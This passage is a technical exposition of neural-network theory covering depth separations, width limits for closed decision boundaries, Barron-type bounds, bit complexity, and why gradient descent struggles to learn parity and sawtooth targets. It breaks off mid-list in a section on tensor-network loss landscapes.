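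Even when a network must match a function's values, whether it needs exponential width depends on the accuracy required. Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved in 2019 that, for each fixed error $\varepsilon$, one hidden layer of width polynomial in $d$ can approximate any radial function with slope at most 1 on the unit ball. However, the exponent in their bound grows like $\varepsilon^{-9}$, which is a billion at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ before any constants. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found a non-radial function with bounded slope and inputs inside the unit ball that keeps the exponential gap between shallow and deeper networks at a fixed error of 0.05. Their lower bound assumes that the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large. The function embeds a yes-or-no calculation on binary strings into the ball, so it also doesn't look much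 like an ordinary classification problem.

### Gradient descent on balls

Safran and Shamir also ran an experiment in 100 dimensions. They drew 500,000 points in random directions, at distances from the origin spread evenly between 0 and 2, and trained ReLU networks to output 1 within distance 1 and 0 beyond it. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units reached a clearly lower error than one with a single hidden layer of 800 units, even though the first had about 10,000 weights and the second had about 80,000.

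They attribute the gap to approximation error, but their theorem only weakly supports that. At $d = 100$ it rules out only squared errors below $c \times 10^{-8}$, for some unstated constant $c$ and under a different distribution from the experiment's. The experiment also scored the networks' raw outputs against 0 and 1, so it doesn't show that the shallow networks would have classified badly if a cutoff had been applied to those outputs.

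Safran and Lee (2022), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, supply a proof that training can succeed. Their network has one hidden layer of S-shaped units, and an output unit that clips the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Gradient descent reaches squared error $\varepsilon$ with high probability, using a width, a number of examples and a number of steps that are all polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem has several conditions:

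- The ball is centred at the origin and has a radius between 1 and 2.
- The distribution of the data looks the same in every direction. A fixed share of the points lies within distance 2, the distances don't bunch too tightly near the possible radii, and very distant points are rare enough.
- The hidden weights are random draws from a normal distribution and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights.

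The proof first shows that, with enough random hidden units, some set of output weights fits the examples well. It then shows that the gradient points towards those weights, that gradient descent finds a good fit, and that this fit carries over to new cases. Proving that gradient descent succeeds is difficult even with the hidden layer fixed, because the clipping can in general create exponentially many poor local minima.

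The same paper proves that the clipping is needed to match the indicator. If the clipping is removed and each input is the sum of two random vectors of length 1, the squared error under standard gradient descent stays above 1/400 unless training runs for exponential time.

The positive result shows that training can succeed for one boundary, but the guarantee is far from practical. The sufficient width grows like $\varepsilon^{-5}$, and the number of examples grows roughly as the cube of the width. The task is also easy for anyone who knows its form, since only the radius is unknown. One could estimate the radius by sorting the examples by distance from the center and finding where the labels change.

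### Networks too narrow to close a boundary

A network needs at least one hidden layer with more units than it has inputs to approximate a function with a bounded level surface, such as a sphere, no matter how many layers it has. Johnson (2018) proves this in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* for most common activation functions, including sigmoidal functions and the ReLU.

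Suppose each layer has exactly $d$ units, the activation function is strictly increasing, and no layer's weights collapse a dimension. Each layer then bends and stretches space without folding it, so different inputs never land on the same point. The output unit cuts the stretched space with a flat plane. That space is an open region that doesn't contain its edge, so the cut extends towards the edge without ending inside the region. In the input space, the cut therefore extends to infinity and can't form a closed boundary. Johnson then shows that small changes to the weights and the activation function turn every other narrow network into one of this kind, and that limits of such networks can't have closed boundaries either.

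To illustrate the theorem, Johnson trained two networks on points in the plane, with one class clustered in the centre and the other in a ring around it. The network with six hidden layers of two units each learned an open boundary, with a narrow neck leading out through the ring, while the network with one hidden layer of three units learned a closed boundary.

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, state the result for classifiers. In a network no wider than its input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that each region is also connected, under stricter conditions. The layers must not widen from one to the next, the weight matrices must have full rank, and the activation function must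 be strictly increasing and take every real value, which excludes the plain ReLU. With a single hidden layer, the function doesn't need to take every real value. The two-unit XOR network shows that a region can be disconnected when these conditions aren't met. Its answer is 0 on two separate half-planes, and its weight matrix doesn't have full rank because both hidden units depend on the same sum $x_1 + x_2$. Each half-plane is unbounded, consistent with the result of Beise and colleagues.

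A narrow network may do better in practice than these theorems suggest. They show that a channel must run from the ball to the edge of the data, but they set no minimum thickness for it. If few inputs fall in the channel, it causes few errors.

For logistic units the limit is exact: $d$ units per layer are too few for a ball, and a single layer of $d+1$ is enough. Point the input weights $w_1, \dots, w_{d+1}$ at the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in space, and give every unit the bias 1. For small $h$,

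$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1} \sigma(1 + h\, w_i \cdot x) \;\approx\; (d+1)\,\sigma(1) + \frac{h^2 \sigma''(1)}{2}\cdot\frac{d+1}{d}\,|x|^2 .$$

The first-order terms cancel because the corners add up to zero, and the second-order terms add up to a multiple of $|x|^2$. The leftover terms shrink like $h^3$. On any bounded region, a cutoff on this sum therefore gives a boundary as close to a sphere as desired. With 100 inputs, the minimum number of logistic units needed to do this is 101.

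In the plane, three logistic units with $h = 0.1$ keep the boundary within 0.4% of a circle of radius 1. That is closer than the polygon from 24 threshold units, whose corners stick out by 0.9%. However, the three logistic units need a very precise cutoff. Their sum falls by only about 0.0007 between the centre of the disc and its edge, so a small rounding error in the cutoff moves the boundary a long way.

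### Bounds for whole classes of boundaries

A ball is a convenient example, but an engineer rarely knows the boundary in advance. General bounds replace the formula by some measure of how complicated the target is. The best-known one that avoids exponential growth in the number of inputs goes back to Barron's 1993 theorem. With $n$ hidden units in one layer, the mean squared error is at most of order

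$$\frac{C^2}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the target. In Barron's version, $C$ comes from the target's Fourier transform: multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. Functions with strong, rapid waves have a large $C$.

Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, gives a version that explains the $1/n$. The target is assumed to be an average over an infinite population of hidden units, each with its own output weight. If we average $n$ units drawn at random from that population, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it does in an opinion poll. Welper's bound is $2C^2/n$, where $C$ is now the total size of the contributions needed to build the target. Positive and negative contributions both count in full, so a target that relies on large contributions cancelling has a large $C$.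 With $C = 10$ and a permitted squared error of 0.01, the bound gives 20,000 units, whatever the number of inputs.

$C$ can still grow with the number of inputs, $d$. Safran and colleagues (2019) use a related constant, with squared frequencies, and note that it can be infinite even for a radial function with slope at most 1. Smoothing the function slightly makes the constant finite, but their bound on it is exponential in $d$. Barron's $C$ is infinite for the 0/1 indicator of a ball, because only continuous functions have a finite $C$. The score $|x|^2$ on a cube has a much smaller $C$, at most $d$ times that of a single squared input, because the constant of a sum is never more than the sum of the constants.

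The random draw is a method of proof, and an engineer would have to know the target already to carry it out. Welper warns that the right distribution of hidden units is unavailable in practice, and that a poor choice can make the bound infinite. The paper also proposes a modified training loss whose local minima, over distributions of units, achieve errors of Barron's type. This is a step towards a training guarantee, but it doesn't bound how long gradient descent takes on a finite network.

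Other bounds depend on the target's smoothness $s$ (roughly, how many derivatives it has), such as the earlier rate of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ for shallow networks. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* that very deep ReLU networks can need only about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$ weights, but each weight then needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$ bits, so the total is still about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ bits.

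These rates carry over to decision boundaries. Suppose the boundary is the graph of a function, $x_d = g(x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$, with smoothness $s$. A network can compute the score $x_d - g$ and apply a cutoff at zero. If it approximates $g$ within $\varepsilon$, every misclassified point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, measured along the last axis. Since $g$ has only $d-1$ inputs, about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/s}$ weights are enough. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, this number grows almost as fast as the earlier bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but with 99 derivatives, halving $\varepsilon$ only doubles it. A closed surface such as a sphere needs several graphs patched together, which doesn't change the rate.

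### Networks as small as an algorithm

A function's smoothness alone is a poor guide to the size of network needed to approximate it. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, compare the square root with a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged random walk of a particle in a fluid. Both are about equally smooth by the standard measure, which gives a network size of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for each. But the square root can be computed by a short procedure, and their theory reduces the network size for it to $\varepsilon^{-1}$.

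Their main theorem shows that if a fixed sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications, divisions, roots and maxima, computes the target within $\varepsilon$, then a network can compute it within $2\varepsilon$. The network replaces each operation with a small block of units and keeps the connections between operations, so its depth and size follow from those of the sequence. If the activation function isn't piecewise linear, the number of units is roughly the number of operations. Testing whether a point lies in a 100-dimensional ball, for example, takes 100 multiplications, 99 additions and a comparison.

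ReLU networks need slightly more units, because they have to approximate multiplication with linear pieces. Safran and Shamir use rapidly oscillating sawtooth functions to construct a network whose width and depth both grow only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At high accuracy, this takes far fewer units than a single ReLU layer. For the 100-dimensional ball, the single layer needs 2,000 units for an error of 0.25 in the squared radius, but two million for an error a million times smaller.

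A more striking example from Kratsios and colleagues is finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network of $k$ places. The general bound on neural network size for functions with limited slope grows like $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$ for some constant $c$. The standard algorithm uses about $k^3$ additions and comparisons, and a neural network built from it has a size of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for fixed $k$.

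The size of the network the theorem provides depends on the algorithm available. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through $k$ places, the algorithm Kratsios and colleagues list takes about $k^2 2^k$ operations, so the resulting network is exponentially large too. Nobody has written down a short sequence of elementary operations that tells cats from dogs in photographs. If one exists, a small network exists as well, but the theorem doesn't help to find either. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power hardly distinguishes one architecture from another, and that comparisons should focus on matters such as inductive bias and optimization.

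### Few units, many bits

If we measure size only by the number of units, a tiny network can approximate any continuous function on the $d$-dimensional cube. Cheng and colleagues construct a network with $d+1$ hidden units that comes within any chosen error of any such function. Only the weights depend on the function and the error. They also prove that when $d \ge 2$, $d$ hidden units are not enough to approximate every continuous function this closely, regardless of depth and for essentially any activation function.

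The network is a lookup table:

1. The first hidden layer has $d$ units. Each rounds one input down to a grid line.
2. A weighted sum combines the rounded values into a single number, the address of the grid cell that contains the input.
3. One unit in the second hidden layer adds this address to a huge stored integer, whose digits encode the target's value in every cell. Its activation function is designed to return the value for that address.
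4. The output unit rescales this value.

The three-unit network therefore still contains the grid from the universal approximation proofs, encoded in the digits of one weight. In the more compact of the two versions, the integer stores the differences between neighbouring cells, using one base-5 digit for each. With two inputs, a slope of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the grid has 441 points and the weight takes about 1,000 bits. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. With 100 inputs instead of two, the grid has $21^{100}$ points, or about $10^{132}$.

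Cheng and colleagues prove that no encoding can avoid this growth. For functions with limited slope, they show that the worst case takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ bits, using a counting argument like the one for targets with independent peaks and dips, and their network achieves this rate. More generally, if changing the inputs by $t$ can change the function by at most a fixed multiple of $t^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the number of bits grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$.

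Gradient descent also cannot train such a network. Its activation function is flat except for jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The engineer would instead have to compute the stored integer from the target's value at every grid point, and knowing those values already amounts to knowing the decision boundary.

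## Sawtooth and parity: small networks that gradient descent does not find

The three-unit lookup table needs a specially designed activation function, but small networks of ordinary units can compute sawtooth and parity functions. Gradient descent starting from the usual random weights still makes almost no progress on large versions of either function.

### Folding a line ten times

On the interval from 0 to 1, the triangle map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again:

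$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\ 2(1-x) & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

Two ReLU units compute it, since on this interval

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12).$$

Applying $T$ to its own output produces two triangles. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ traces a whole triangle. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $T(x)$ falls back to 0, and $T(T(x))$ traces the triangle again in reverse. Each further copy of $T$ doubles the number of peaks, so $k$ copies give a sawtooth with $2^{k-1}$ peaks and $2^k$ straight pieces. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) gives the general rule that composing a wave with $s$ peaks and one with $t$ peaks produces $2st$ peaks.

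For $k = 10$, the network has 20 units in ten hidden layers of two, with 61 weights and biases in total. The sawtooth crosses ½ once on each of its 1,024 pieces, so a cutoff at ½ gives a decision boundary of 1,024 points.

A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 ReLU units to produce the same 1,024 crossings. With a single input, each unit bends the output at only one point, so $m$ units give at most $m+1$ straight pieces, and each piece crosses the cutoff at most once.

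A much smaller layer can't even come close. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proves this by counting. For one hidden layer the argument goes as follows:

1. Take the 1,024 points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The sawtooth equals the label at every one of them.
2. A layer of $m$ units crosses the cutoff at most $m+1$ times, so its answer is constant on each of at most $m+2$ intervals.
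3. At most $2(m+2)$ points lie in intervals that contain only one or two points. The rest lie in intervals with at least three. Because the labels alternate, at least a third of those points get the wrong answer.

A layer of 100 units misclassifies at least 27% of the points, and any layer of up to 254 units misclassifies at least a sixth of them.

For deeper networks, Telgarsky uses the fact that adding two functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, while composing them can give the product. A ReLU network with $l$ layers of $m$ units has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces, so this limit grows exponentially with depth. With 100 folds, for example, a five-layer network needs more than about 345,000 units per layer to get its error below a sixth, while a network with 100 layers of two units makes no errors.

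As before, the number of units is only a partial measure of complexity. Each layer doubles any error in its input, so after ten layers an error of 0.001 in $x$ has grown to about 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures size by a norm of the weights, and by that measure the advantage of depth disappears. For instance, if each triangle is only half as tall, the output of one layer never passes ½, where the next layer would fold it, so composing the layers still produces only a single triangle. Measuring size in bits, however, makes the deep network look even smaller, because all ten folds use the same weights.

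### Parity with one unit per input

Parity extends XOR to more inputs. Given $n$ bits and a subset $S$ of them, the answer is 1 when an odd number of the bits in $S$ are 1. Flipping any bit in $S$ flips the answer, and the other bits have no effect.

Suppose first that $S$ contains all $n$ bits. Let hidden unit $j$ be a threshold unit that outputs 1 when at least $j$ inputs are 1, and let the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. If $c$ inputs are 1, the first $c$ units are on and the output is the sum $1 - 1 + 1 - \dots$ with $c$ terms. This is 1 when $c$ is odd and 0 when $c$ is even. For $n = 3$ there are four cases:

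| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a smaller subset, the network needs only one hidden unit for each bit in $S$, with the input weights outside $S$ set to zero. Thirty hidden units can therefore compute any of the $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) parities of 30 bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a ReLU version that uses one more unit than the number of bits in $S$ and keeps the weights moderate.

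### Why the gradient hardly depends on the subset

Training has to find which bits are in $S$. The answer, written $\chi_S(x)$, is −1 if an odd number of bits in $S$ are 1 and +1 otherwise. For two different subsets $S$ and $R$, the product $\chi_S(x)\chi_R(x)$ is the parity of the bits in exactly one of them. Flipping any one of those bits flips the sign of the product, so its average over all $2^n$ inputs is zero.

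A network that computes the parity of the wrong subset is thus right on exactly half of the inputs. This is true even if its subset differs from $S$ by a single bit, so we cannot tell from its accuracy that it is close.

The same cancellation affects the gradient. Let $F(x)$ be the network's output and $g(x)$ its derivative with respect to one weight. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(F - \chi_S)^2$, the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is

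$$\text{avg}[F g] - \text{avg}[\chi_S\, g].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. Since the $2^n$ parities are mutually uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1,

$$\sum_{S} \big(\text{avg}[\chi_S\, g]\big)^2 = \text{avg}[g^2].$$

All the possible targets share one fixed total. For a randomly chosen subset, the expected square of the second term is therefore only $\text{avg}[g^2]/2^n$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, add this up over all the weights. The part of the gradient that varies with the target has a mean square of at most

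$$\frac{G^2}{2^n},$$

where $G^2$ is the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The bound also covers common classification losses, and it holds for every architecture. A larger network helps only through a larger $G$.

With $n = 30$, the squared signal is about a billionth of $G^2$, so the signal's typical size is $G/2^{15}$. An average over $m$ random examples has an error of about $G/\sqrt{m}$, so reducing the error to the size of the signal takes about a billion examples, as many as there are inputs. At $n = 48$, the signal is $2^{-24}$ of $G$, the size of a rounding error in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

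Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities of random subsets of the input bits, using one layer of $10n$ ReLU units, several times more than parity needs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew, and around $n = 30$ the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. Overparameterization had made XOR much easier to train, but it did not help here. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the approximation error is zero and the failure is an optimization error.

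### Statistical queries and Gaussian elimination

Michael Kearns had proved a more general result in 1998, that no statistical query algorithm can learn all parities efficiently. Such an algorithm never receives individual examples, only averages of chosen quantities over the data, each accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent on a full data set fits this description, because each gradient is an average.

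*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) presents a later bound, under which an algorithm needs at least $(D\tau^2 - 1)/2$ queries of tolerance $\tau$. Here $D$ is the statistical query dimension, roughly the number of nearly uncorrelated targets in the family. For parities on $n$ bits, $D = 2^n$, so with 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ queries.

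Yet parity is easy for an algorithm that works on individual examples. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns $s_i$, in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. Take three bits and three examples: the input (1, 1, 0) has answer 1, (0, 1, 1) has answer 1, and (1, 1, 1) has answer 0. So

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0.$$

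Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3 = 1$, and then $s_2 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$. The target is the parity of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination, the school method for linear equations, finds the subset this way for any $n$. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9% of the time. So parity is learnable in Valiant's sense, but not by gradient descent on ordinary networks.

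Gaussian elimination relies on correct labels. If a small random share of them are wrong, combining equations spreads the errors until the solution is useless. Noisy parity seems to be hard for every algorithm, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that difficulty for their security.

The statistical query bound also does not rule out learning parities with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method in practice. SGD computes each step from one example or a small batch, and a single example contains more information than a rough average. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a nearly constant average gradient does not prove that SGD fails, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed networks on which SGD learns parities. The architecture and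 starting weights make training carry out a general-purpose computation, which can include Gaussian elimination, but someone would build such a network only if they already had the algorithm.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026) close part of this gap for ordinary networks in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They study targets that are periodic functions of one direction in the input space, a continuous analogue of parity. They prove that standard SGD, with one example per step and no added noise, cannot train a two-layer network to learn these targets from a number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs, $n$. When the signal is weak, the first-layer weights move roughly like a random walk. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the relevant one is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs, and the weights stay about that poorly aligned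 for a very long time.

### Targets that shallow networks cannot approximate even weakly

The parity argument depends on having a large family of possible targets. The sawtooth with a given number of folds is a single function, but gradient descent fails on it for a related reason.

The sawtooth becomes a classification target if we label its $2^k$ equal stripes alternately +1 and −1. Near ordinary starting weights, the derivative of the network's output with respect to any one weight is a function $g(x)$ with a moderate slope of at most $L$. Corresponding points in neighbouring stripes are $2^{-k}$ apart, so $g$ differs between them by at most $L/2^k$. Because their labels are opposite, the two stripes' contributions to the correlation between $g$ and the target almost cancel. Over the whole interval, that correlation is at most $L/2^{k+1}$. With ten folds ($k = 10$) this is $L/2{,}048$,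 which is small but might still be usable. With 30 folds it is less than half a billionth of $L$.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, turn this into a general theorem. They use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yF(x))$ for a label $y$ of ±1, which equals 1 for a network that always outputs zero. A type of network weakly approximates a sequence of targets $f_1, f_2, \dots$ if it gets the loss on $f_k$ below 1 by at least $1/p(k)$ for some polynomial $p$. This is a very low bar. The theorem has these assumptions:

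- Inputs are uniform on the cube $[0,1]^d$, the number of inputs $d$ stays fixed, and no target exceeds some constant $C$ in size.
- Three-layer ReLU networks, meaning two hidden layers and an output, cannot get the loss on $f_k$ below $1 - 1/\alpha(k)$, even with a width of $2d\,\alpha(k)^d$. Here $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial.
- The network in training can have any depth, but its number of weights $q(k)$ is polynomial. Within a distance of at least $1/k$ from the starting weights, its outputs and their derivatives change at a rate of at most $L$.
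- Training uses exact gradient descent, with the loss averaged over the whole distribution.

After $t + 1$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the loss has then fallen by at most

$$\frac{21\, L^2 C^2 \max(1, \eta^2)\sqrt{d\, q(k)}\; t^2}{\alpha(k)}.$$

This is negligible for any polynomial number of steps and a polynomial learning rate. The proof resembles the stripe argument. Each derivative $g$ changes slowly with the input, so three-layer networks of the stated width can approximate it. If no such network correlates with the target, then $g$ doesn't either, so the gradient is tiny.

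Malach and colleagues apply this to the striped target, which networks with at most $\sqrt{k}$ layers and polynomial width cannot weakly approximate. A network with $k$ layers can represent the target perfectly, but gradient descent on that network barely changes the loss.

Gradient descent can learn a function only if shallow networks can weakly approximate it, but this condition is not sufficient. For example, a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units can compute parity exactly, yet gradient descent fails to learn it.

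The assumptions also limit where the theorem applies. The condition on derivatives covers smooth activation functions but not the ReLU in the trained network, although Malach and colleagues expect an extension. Under further conditions, they can add random noise to the steps, but they can't replace exact gradients with SGD. Because $d$ is fixed and appears as an exponent in the width, the theorem applies to targets with extremely fine detail. It doesn't cover the thin shells or the balls in the earlier depth separations, which one hidden layer seems able to approximate weakly.

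The same paper shows that statistical query algorithms can do slightly better than chance on a family of targets if and only if the family has a fixed list of polynomially many features such that, for every target, some weighted sum of the features with moderate weights beats the trivial loss. Parities have no such list, because each feature's squared correlations with the $2^n$ parities have a fixed total, so most of them are tiny.

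### Parities of a few bits

A random subset of 30 bits usually has about 15 members. If the target depends on only three or four bits, the search is far smaller, because there are 4,060 subsets of size three and 27,405 of size four.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network, including some with a single hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU units, on these sparse parities, with $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 inputs and $s$ = 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits. With at least one of four learning rates, SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a multiple of $s$, close to the statistical query limit of order $n^s$. This is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed small $s$, though the growth got worse on larger problems.

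Networks with $s$ hidden units, just enough to represent the target, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. Training could therefore find a small network in these cases, though less reliably than a wide one.

The error stayed near 50% for most of the training, then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that this was not a random search finally getting lucky, although it looks like one. A random search would have succeeded unusually early in some of their million runs, and none did. The length of a run depended more on the starting weights than on the random order of the examples.

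They attribute the drop to a small difference in the gradients. With the bits written as ±1, a parity is the product of the relevant bits. The gradient for the weight on input $i$ depends on the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over the inputs where the hidden unit is on. If $i$ belongs to $S$, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels one bit and leaves a parity of $s-1$ bits. Otherwise it adds one and gives a parity of $s+1$ bits. For suitable starting weights, a half-space correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights get slightly larger updates. This advantage builds up long before it affects the error, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a network is learning nothing.

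### Targets with intermediate steps

A product of many bits also becomes learnable when the target contains smaller products that lead up to it. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study targets with this staircase structure. With eight inputs of ±1, one of them is a weighted sum of

$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8, \\ f_2 &= x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8, \\ f_3 &= x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8. \end{aligned}$$

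The last term is the parity of all eight bits. If it were the whole target, no product of fewer of those bits would correlate with the target. In $f_1$, each pair correlates with the target directly, so the first layer can find the four pairs. The next layer needs to test only products of those pairs to find the two products of four, and the last layer multiplies these. With 1,024 inputs, a search that multiplies pairs of features it has already found tests fewer than 700,000 products, while a search over all subsets of the inputs would have $2^{1024}$ to consider.

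Ren and colleagues prove that a deep network learns every such target with polynomial size, data and time if each new product combines a bounded number of earlier ones and the number of products and their weights are reasonable. They train the network by layerwise coordinate descent, which trains one layer at a time and adjusts individual weights. The theorem does not cover ordinary gradient descent on all the layers at once.

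They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers cannot approximate a subclass of these targets, which includes the one above with more inputs. The root-mean-square error is at least 1/4 for targets with a mean square of 1. This bound assumes polynomial width, limits on the weights, and smooth activation functions such as the logistic function.

A deep network can learn this target without contradicting the theorem of Malach and colleagues, because shallow networks can approximate it *weakly*, even though they can't approximate it well. With $n = 2^L$ inputs, the pairs in $f_1$ make up $1/L$ of the target's mean square, or a tenth for 1,024 inputs, and a shallow network can compute them. Depth then helps with the rest of the target.

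Extra labels can supply intermediate steps that the target lacks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each showing a sloping line, and asked for the parity of the number of lines that slope one way. Training on the parity alone was slow with a few images and made no visible progress with more, even in 20,000 steps. When they kept the same architecture but also trained the part that processes a single image on the slope of its line, 2,500 steps gave much better results.

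### One fixed target

The gradient bound for parity is an average over subsets, so it can't show that any particular subset is hard. An algorithm can learn any single fixed parity by outputting it without looking at the data. In practice, though, training on the parity of all $n$ bits is no easier than training on the parity of a random subset.

Shoshani and Shamir study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to compute the parity of a fixed set $S$ of input bits. The starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution, and gradient descent includes a little random noise at each step. The loss is the negative correlation between output and target, which is −1 for a network that computes the parity and 0 for one that always outputs zero. They prove that for each fixed $S$, with high probability, the loss stays within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero unless the number of steps or some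 other setting is exponential in the size of $S$.

The reason is again a weak signal, now averaged over the weights instead of the targets. For a random direction $w$, the half-space $w \cdot x > 0$ has a mean squared correlation of less than $6e^{-|S|/4}$ with the parity. Some directions give a much stronger signal, such as the one with equal weights on the bits of $S$, but random initial weights are almost never close to them.

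The theorem's constants are too large for it to explain the failures at 30 bits. For the parity of all $n$ bits, with a minimal network, starting weights of standard deviation 1 and a million steps, its conditions hold only when $n$ is at least about 2,200. For smaller $n$, the evidence is experimental.

Whether gradient descent learns parity can depend on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of all $n$ bits if its hidden weights start at random values of exactly +1 or −1. If the inputs are also written as ±1, a hidden unit with weights $w$ receives $w \cdot x = n - 2c$, where $c$ is the number of places where $w$ and $x$ differ. Whether $c$ is odd or even gives the parity of $x$, up to a sign fixed by $w$, so each hidden unit's input determines the answer before any training.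 With on the order of $n^4$ hidden units, one exact gradient step on the output weights makes the network right on every input.

This success depends on the starting weights. It persists under random changes to them of order $1/n$. But Abbe and colleagues prove that with normally distributed starting weights, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing on any parity of at least half the bits, after any polynomial number of steps.

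A fixed target from number theory behaves in a similar way. The Möbius function $\mu(N)$ is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $N$. Otherwise it is +1 or −1 according to whether $N$ has an even or odd number of prime factors, so $\mu(6) = 1$, $\mu(30) = -1$ and $\mu(12) = 0$. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves that fully connected networks of any width and depth fail to learn it under these conditions:

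- The inputs are either the digits of $N$ in a fixed prime base or its remainders after division by many primes. Each digit or remainder is encoded as a point on a circle.
- The starting weights come from a normal distribution.
- Training is noisy gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps, a polynomial limit on the size of the gradients, and noise that is not too small.

For large enough inputs, the trained network then has almost no chance of beating the constant answer 0 by more than a negligible amount. With $n$ digits, the chance is below $e^{-An^{1/10}}$ for some constant $A$. This bound falls very slowly as $n$ grows, since $n^{1/10}$ is only about 2 even for 1,000 digits.

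The theorem doesn't cover other encodings or methods, such as a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with learned encodings and SGD, but Pozdnyakov doesn't expect those to work either. Earlier experiments fit this view. Transformers given remainders learned to predict somewhat better than chance whether $\mu(N)$ is zero, which depends largely on divisibility by small squares, but they struggled to predict its sign.

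Unlike parity, the Möbius function has no known small network, because the standard method for computing $\mu(N)$ is to factor $N$, which is slow for large numbers. The theorem shows that gradient descent fails to learn the function, but parity shows more clearly that gradient descent can fail even when a small network exists.

### Flat regions without bad minima

With two ReLU units, gradient descent on XOR often got stuck in a local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can represent parity without having such local minima, so they need not be the reason that larger versions of parity are hard to learn.

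Their model is a tree tensor network. Each node takes vectors from the nodes below it and returns a vector that is linear in each of them when the others stay fixed. If we encode the bit 0 as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1), a node with eight adjustable numbers can compute XOR, and a tree of $n-1$ such nodes can compute the parity of $n$ bits. For 32 bits, that is 31 nodes and 248 numbers. Since these networks can represent every parity, Kearns's theorem applies to them, and gradient descent cannot learn the whole family efficiently.

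Even so, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum with zero loss, under four conditions:

- The network can represent the target exactly.
- The loss is the squared error, averaged over all inputs.
- The connections form a tree, without loops.
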